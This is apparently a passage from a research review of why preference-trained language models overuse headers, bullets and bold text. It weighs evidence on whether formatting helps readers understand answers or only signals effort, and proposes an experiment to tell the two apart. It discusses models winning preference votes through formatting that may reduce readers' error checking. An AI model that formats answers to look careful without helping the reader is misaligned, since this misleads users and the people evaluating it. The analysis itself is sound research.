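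Another result gives the substitution account some support. Early in training, raising the reward for list markers reduced the number of headers and bold spans, as we would expect if lists made headers and bold text less valuable. The effect was small and had faded by step 200.

The main forecasts don't depend on this question, because the covariance method deletes nothing from the answers. The interpretation of rent depends on it more. Deleting only headers and bold lowered the gold score more than the proxy score, which suggests that the gold models rewarded them more than the proxy did. Formatting had positive rent only in the joint deletion, where the missing line breaks may have affected the result. If the formatting test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also joined list lines, its 35% figure has the same problem.

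The gold scores are also odd, because removing all the formatting lowered them less than removing only headers and bold. The gold models may score plain paragraphs higher than a list that has lost its bold labels, which would be another case of a partial deletion producing text that nobody would write.

### Formatting in released models

These experiments show that rewarding formatting can create the habit. Measurements of released models show how common the habit is, but they usually give little evidence of its cause.

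*The Last Fingerprint* counted headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold text in 1,000-word essays that models wrote on everyday topics without any instruction about formatting. GPT-4.1 used 6.27 of these elements per 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.15, Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96, and GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used none. People normally write essays in prose, so the same models may format other kinds of answers far more. Each model wrote at most ten of these essays, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

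The contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 suggests that a developer can largely remove the habit, at least for essays. According to the same paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences. Although em dashes aren't markdown, the adjustment shows that developers sometimes set a model's style on purpose, so a change in formatting between two releases could also be deliberate rather than a side effect of training on preferences.

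Formatting also helps make a model's answers recognisable. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time for five chat models, against 20% for guessing. For four smaller open models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, accuracy was 96.3%. When the researchers asked those four for plain text without lists, bold or markdown, it fell only to 91.4%.

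Sun and colleagues conclude that markdown contributes moderately to the differences between post-trained models. Most of what identifies a model comes from other features of its answers. Shuffling the words barely lowered the accuracy of the classifier that predicted which model wrote each answer, so word choice alone can identify a model.

The models in both studies generally followed instructions to avoid formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, only Claude 3.5 Haiku still used any markdown, at 0.9 elements per 1,000 words. The habit is therefore mostly a default that users can override. Both studies tested single answers, so they don't show whether a model would keep following the instruction over a long conversation.

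### Did preference training cause it?

The best evidence from released models compares versions of the same model before and after each stage of training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* makes this comparison for three openly released series, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The researchers gave every version the same 1,000 prompts and counted the answers with formatting. The share of formatted answers rose by 24 percentage points in Tülu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3 between the version trained on example answers and the version trained on preference pairs. Many of the OLMo 3 answers hit the length limit, but raising the limit changed the increases by less than one point.

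The final stage of training in all three series rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and uses no reward model. The amount of formatting stayed flat in that stage, which makes it less likely that further training of any kind increases formatting.

The comparison shows that the increase happened in the preference stage, but not whether the preferred answers won because of their formatting or because they were more thorough.

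A model can also learn to format without any preference training. *The Last Fingerprint* compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned only to predict text with the version that had been through all of Meta's later training. The first produced 28 markdown elements in ten essays, and the second produced 5. Markdown is common in the web pages, software documentation and forum posts that models learn from, so the habit can begin there. Ten essays are a small sample, but they show that later training doesn't always add formatting.

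A model may also pick up the habit by imitation. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on text written by other models inherit many of those models' characteristics. A developer who uses a chat model's heavily formatted answers as training examples could pass on the headers and bullets before any evaluator has compared two answers.

A direct test would run the preference stage of a model such as Tülu 3 twice from the same starting version, once with the original pairs and once with pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers had equal amounts of formatting. If formatting rose by 24 points in the first run and hardly at all in the second, the imbalance in the original pairs would be the likely cause.

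## Whether formatting helps readers understand or only suggests effort

Training on preferences can make a model format most of its answers. Whether this helps readers depends on why people chose formatted answers. One explanation is cueing, in which headings, bold text and lists show readers what matters and how the content fits together, so they find facts faster and remember more. The other is that formatting suggests effort, so readers assume the content is good, although they learn no more than they would from plain text.

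### What each explanation predicts

Suppose we gave people the same answer either with formatting or as plain text, and measured more than their preference. The table shows what adding the formatting should change:

| Measure | If formatting works as a cue | If formatting works as an effort signal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and memory | Better, mainly for the points that the layout marks | No change |
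| Time to find a fact | Shorter | No change |
| Total reading time | Shorter or longer | No change, or shorter because readers check less |
| Detection of errors | Better for errors that the layout makes easier to see, perhaps worse for others | Worse, because readers trust the answer and check less |
| Preference | For the formatted version, when the layout suits the content | For the formatted version, even when the layout is arbitrary |

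Votes can't show whether formatting helps readers understand or only suggests effort, and total reading time is hard to interpret too. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (2019), which pooled 88 comparisons from 56 investigations, found that people learned more, and spent longer learning, when educational media came in meaningful segments instead of one continuous unit. Someone who spends longer on a bulleted answer may therefore be confused, or may be taking more in.

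Cueing and inferred effort can also operate together. Let $\Delta C$ be the change in how well a reader understands an answer when someone adds formatting, and $\Delta E$ the change in how much effort the reader thinks went into it. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights that the reader gives to each, the log-odds of choosing the formatted version are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,\Delta C + b\,\Delta E$$

The two annotators in Soumik's experiment chose markdown 57% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.28. This preference could come entirely from better understanding, or half from understanding and half from apparent effort. Markdown could even lower the log-odds by 0.10 by making answers harder to understand and raise them by 0.38 by suggesting effort, in which case people would prefer the version they understood less well. A full account would also need a term for readers who simply like how the page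 looks.

### Evidence that cues help people learn

Most of the evidence for cueing comes from educational psychology, where researchers add headings, emphasis or visual pointers to learning materials. In theory, these cues guide attention to what is important, which leaves students more mental capacity to connect new ideas to what they already know, according to a summary for teachers from ACU, an Australian university.

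The largest meta-analysis in that summary, by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey (2018), covers 103 studies with 12,201 participants. Zilinskas and colleagues report that it found signalling improved, on average, both retention (remembering the material) and transfer (applying it to new problems). Learners also reported less mental load and looked more at the relevant material. The appearance of effort alone wouldn't improve retention or transfer.

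In *Data for meta-analysis*, Richter, Scheiter and Eitel examined signals that connect text to pictures. Across 27 studies with 2,464 participants, they found a correlation of 0.17 between signalling and performance on comprehension and transfer tests, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.22. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the average learner with signals would outscore about 63% of those without. Because the signals linked text to pictures, the figure isn't an estimate for headings or bold text.

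The two meta-analyses differ on who benefits. Richter and colleagues found that signals mainly helped learners with little prior knowledge, whereas Schneider and colleagues found no such difference. This matters for chatbots because some users may be new to a subject while others only want to check a detail. If signals mainly help novices, an average over all users would hide that some benefit greatly and others not at all.

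A study from the early web comes much closer to testing markdown. Nielsen and Morkes (1997), in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, compared five writing styles on a sample website. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, explains that users performed the same tasks on every version, and that the original was promotional text about Nebraska. The table shows how much each revision improved the measured usability of the site:

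| Version | What changed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | About half as many words | 58% |
| Scannable | Same text, in a layout that is easier to scan | 47% |
| Objective | No promotional language | 27% |
| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

The scannable version of the sample paragraph turns a sentence that names six attractions into a bulleted list and keeps the words, so the two versions differ almost only in layout. The researchers asked users for their opinions and also measured their time, errors, memory and grasp of the site's structure. The result is good evidence that layout can help people use a page.

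Nielsen's study is weaker evidence about comprehension. It gives a single combined figure for the scannable version, without a margin of error, so most of the 47% improvement could have come from finding facts faster. The sample paragraph also suits a list unusually well. It names six attractions without relating them to each other, so breaking up the sentence loses no reasoning. Cutting the text in half helped more than the new layout, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena tend to favour longer answers. This may be because promotional writing contains more that a reader can do without than chatbot answers do.

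Chatbot answers differ from lessons and websites in other ways. The author of a lesson decides what students need to remember, marks it, and has normally checked that it is true. A chatbot may put a trivial or false statement in bold. Students in a learning experiment usually expect a test, while a chatbot user may want one fact or a program that runs. In an arena, the user also has to compare two answers, and the layout could make them easier to compare without making the content easier to remember. If every sentence contains bold text, the bold no longer shows which sentence matters most.

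Nielsen found that 79% of test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word. Users who have just asked a specific question may read the reply more closely, and would then need formatting cues less.

### Evidence that people infer quality from effort

Formatting can win votes by signaling effort only if readers see it as a sign of effort and see effort as a sign of quality. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people infer quality from effort.

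Kruger and colleagues (2004), in *The effort heuristic*, ran three experiments and proposed that people use the effort behind a piece of work to estimate how good it is. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, first repeated two of the experiments with participants from the online work platform MTurk. The results supported the findings of Experiment 2 but not those of Experiment 1. A revised version of Experiment 1, with participants from another platform, gave a mixed result.

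The effect of apparent effort on judgments of quality is hard to reproduce, perhaps partly because it depends on context. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) reported two experiments in which what people inferred from effort changed easily. Bullets and bold text might therefore suggest care to one reader and filler to another, especially one who has seen hundreds of chatbot answers with the same layout. Apparent effort is also a poor guide to quality here, because a language model can add headings by generating a few tokens, whereas a person who adds them to a report has at least spent time on its structure.

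None of these experiments varied formatting, so they apply to it only by analogy. Some evidence hints that readers take presentation as a sign of effort. Nielsen observed that links to other sites made a page more credible because they showed that its authors "have done their homework". Scale also gave apparent effort as one possible explanation for its users' preference for slower answers.

In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), participants consistently preferred explanations written by language models to those written by people, although the models' explanations scored lower on expert measures of health communication, such as persuasive strategies and the expression of certainty. The researchers suggest that structure, clarity and a neutral tone made the models' explanations seem complete and professional. However,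 they compared different texts by different writers and did not test whether the structure created that impression.

Formatting could also make a claim more believable by making it easier to take in. The nearest evidence is about wording. Hansen and Wänke (2010) found that people judged trivia statements more likely to be true when they were worded concretely rather than abstractly. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons designed two large replications of that experiment, because such small differences in wording could also affect political, legal or health choices. An experiment on formatting would keep the wording of a claim the same and change only whether it appeared as a bullet or in a paragraph.

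*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined the research on hard-to-read text and found no overall effect on learning, although some earlier experiments had found that people recalled more details from such text. This removes one argument for avoiding layout, that dense prose might be better because it makes readers work. The result provides little evidence about cueing, because the difficulty came from features such as a faint typeface, which makes words harder to see, whereas a missing heading makes it harder to see how an answer is organised.

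### How well people check AI answers in different layouts

The most relevant studies of whether an AI answer's structure helps readers find errors have had mixed results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, using six formats. One was an ordinary sequence of steps, known as a chain of thought. Others began with a plan, divided the problem into subproblems or applied a reusable template.

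Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they put a single error into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it and identify its type. Participants preferred solutions with plans or subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in ordinary chains of thought. They more often reported errors in correct solutions when those solutions used the formats they preferred. They also said that they trusted those formats highly and had little willingness to verify them.

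If the formatting signaled effort, that would explain why participants trusted the answers and did little checking. It explains the false alarms less well, because readers reassured by the layout should be slower to suspect a correct solution. Participants may have found the extra parts confusing. Under either explanation, people can prefer a structure that makes checking harder.

The study doesn't isolate layout, because GPT-5 wrote a separate solution for each format. A solution that starts with a plan, for example, has the plan as extra text. In the factual problems, the researchers put errors only into the subproblem and template formats, so those two have nine flawed solutions each, while the other four have six each. If factual errors are harder to find, the overall scores make those two formats look worse than they are. Lim and colleagues also report results for each kind of problem,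 which are a safer basis for comparison.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) found some benefit from a clearer layout. Virk and Liu asked marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in eight data analyses by a language model. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered the best performers a bonus. Ten people read explanations in paragraphs, under the headings "Methods" and "Results". In a later survey, 18 others read explanations divided into clear steps, and half of these explanations also listed two alternatives for each step.

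One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who read the steps noticed this, compared with five of the ten who read paragraphs and four of the nine who read the steps with alternatives. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical, so the added material, though well organised, may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

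These groups are so small that, even if layout made no difference, a gap at least as unlikely as eight of nine against five of ten would arise about one time in seven. This was also the only flaw that the steps made substantially easier to detect, and the second survey used new AI responses, so the content may have differed as well as the layout. Participants who read the steps described the AI's methods more fully, but this may not reflect better comprehension, because their descriptions often mirrored the AI's outline, which a person can copy without understanding.

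A third study, *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), asked evaluators to compare two whole texts, one written by AI and one by a human. About 54% preferred the human text and 25% the AI text, while around 20% criticised both. Those who rated the AI text at least as highly praised its logic and clear structure, but they mistook its fabricated evidence for real research data. The structure may have reassured them, though they might have missed the fabrication in any layout. People who preferred the human text also made errors, such as reading an off-topic passage as coherent.

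None of these studies gave people the same AI answer with and without markdown and then tested what they understood or whether they noticed a mistake. Soumik and Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people matched versions but only asked which they preferred. The existing experiments therefore don't show whether people prefer formatting because it helps them understand an answer or because it suggests effort.

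### When layout hides a link or stresses a mistake

Cueing can make an answer worse, because readers follow a cue whether or not it marks the right thing. Suppose someone asks why a garden pump has failed, and the answer is:

> The pump stopped because the fuse blew, and the fuse blew because water got into the housing.

A model that favours lists might write this instead:

- The pump stopped.
- The fuse blew.
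- Water got into the housing.

The list includes all three events but leaves out both uses of "because", so a reader may replace the fuse, leave the housing wet and blow the new fuse too. A comprehension test would reveal this loss only if readers were asked what to repair first. A test of which events occurred would show no loss, and might even favour the list.

Bold text can do similar damage. Suppose an answer reads "The museum is **free on Sundays**, but you need to book", when entry is actually free on Saturdays. The bold draws attention to the phrase, as intended, so someone who skims the answer will remember the false part and turn up on the wrong day. A reader who knows the museum might spot the mistake sooner because of the bold. But if "you need to book" were in bold instead, that reader might miss the mistake.

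An experiment on error detection has to record where each error is. If formatting helps people find errors in bold text but makes them miss errors elsewhere, the average could show no effect.

### Why bold might matter less in longer conversations

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that cueing may explain why bold text is less strongly associated with votes in Compar:IA's multi-turn conversations. Bold text and headings may help voters see an answer's priorities, but this help may matter less once voters have seen how each model follows instructions, responds to corrections and keeps track of context.

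Inferred effort explains the pattern at least as well, because a voter who has seen several replies from a model has less need to guess its quality from the layout. Cueing, as educational psychologists use the term, doesn't clearly predict a decline, because a long conversation contains more text and help finding the important parts could become more valuable.

Cueing would predict a decline if voters learned about the subject as they went along and so needed fewer cues. The finding by Richter and colleagues about prior knowledge partly supports that idea, but the larger meta-analysis does not. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a learner's prior knowledge differs from a voter's experience of a conversation.

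The study also compares bold with variety of vocabulary, which predicted votes almost as well in multi-turn conversations as in single-turn ones. A voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. Perhaps people who vote after one question rely more on appearance. But the number of turns doesn't measure attention, and someone who votes after one question may have read every word.

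The data release doesn't connect votes to voters' reasons, such as "clear formatting". Those reasons might have helped show whether formatting aided understanding, but they would still be ambiguous, because a voter who was only impressed by the layout might also call it clear.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting cues without changing the content, and recording scrolling or reading time with users' consent. If cueing explains the pattern, they expect the change to affect choices more in single-turn comparisons than in multi-turn ones. But the same result is expected if readers instead infer effort from the formatting, so the votes still couldn't show which explanation is right. The researchers would also have to assign the number of turns at random.

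### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment needs a layout that looks careful but has no value as a cue. Researchers could start with a set of questions, write a correct answer to each, and make a copy of each answer with one false statement. They would then prepare every answer in three layouts with the same words in the same order:

- **Plain:** ordinary paragraphs.
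- **Useful:** bold on the points that matter most to the question, and lists for items that belong together.
- **Arbitrary:** as much bold and as many list items as in the useful layout, but with bold on minor words and breaks that don't follow the content.

If cueing is the whole explanation, readers should understand the usefully formatted version best and the arbitrarily formatted version no better than the plain one. If inferred effort is the whole explanation, readers should learn equally from all three but prefer both formatted versions to the plain one. The arbitrary layout must look professional at first sight, or readers may think it careless. A pilot study could show people each page for two seconds and check that they think both formatted versions took the same effort.

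The main experiment would go like this:

1. Each participant reads one randomly chosen version of each answer, while a computer records the time.
2. The participant rates how much effort seems to have gone into the answer and how far they trust it.
3. With the answer hidden, the participant answers questions about its facts, about how they are connected, and about a new problem that requires them.
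4. The answer reappears, and the participant says whether it contains an error and marks where.
5. For a new set of questions, the participant chooses between two answers. Some pairs contain the same answer in two layouts. Others set a correct answer against an incorrect one, with the formatting assigned to either at random.

Participants should read only one version before the comprehension test, because reading the same content twice would teach them more, but they can still see all three layouts across different questions. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), an experiment on the speed and order in which AI text appears, similarly showed each participant every style once per genre. Participants will read more suspiciously once they know they must look for errors, so a separate group should skip step 4.

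The researchers should also tell a random half of the participants that a program added the formatting automatically. These participants would see the same formatting but have much less reason to infer effort from it. If their preference for formatted answers is weaker than the other half's, inferred effort probably explains some of the preference.

Counting the errors that people catch isn't enough, because someone who flags every answer will catch them all. A standard measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people separate real signals from noise, uses both the share of incorrect answers that readers flag, $H$, and the share of correct answers that they wrongly flag, $F$:

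$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. These invented results show why both shares matter:

| Layout and its effect | Incorrect answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Formatted, and readers trust it more | 45% | 11% | 1.1 |
| Formatted, and errors are easier to see | 70% | 14% | 1.6 |

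Readers who trust the formatted answers catch fewer errors than readers of plain text because they are less willing to object, though they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones equally well. Cues should improve that ability, measured by $d'$, at least when they draw attention to the error.

The experiment would need many readers to show that formatting has no effect on comprehension. If the true benefit were 0.35 standard deviations, as in the research on text and pictures, a study with one score per reader would need about 130 readers per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A benefit of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 per layout. Scoring each reader on several answers would reduce these numbers, but finding no difference with 50 readers per layout would not rule out a useful benefit.

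The questions should include some that ask for steps, some for a comparison and some for a cause. A list could help people follow a recipe but make them worse at working out why a pump failed, and an average over all the questions would hide both results.
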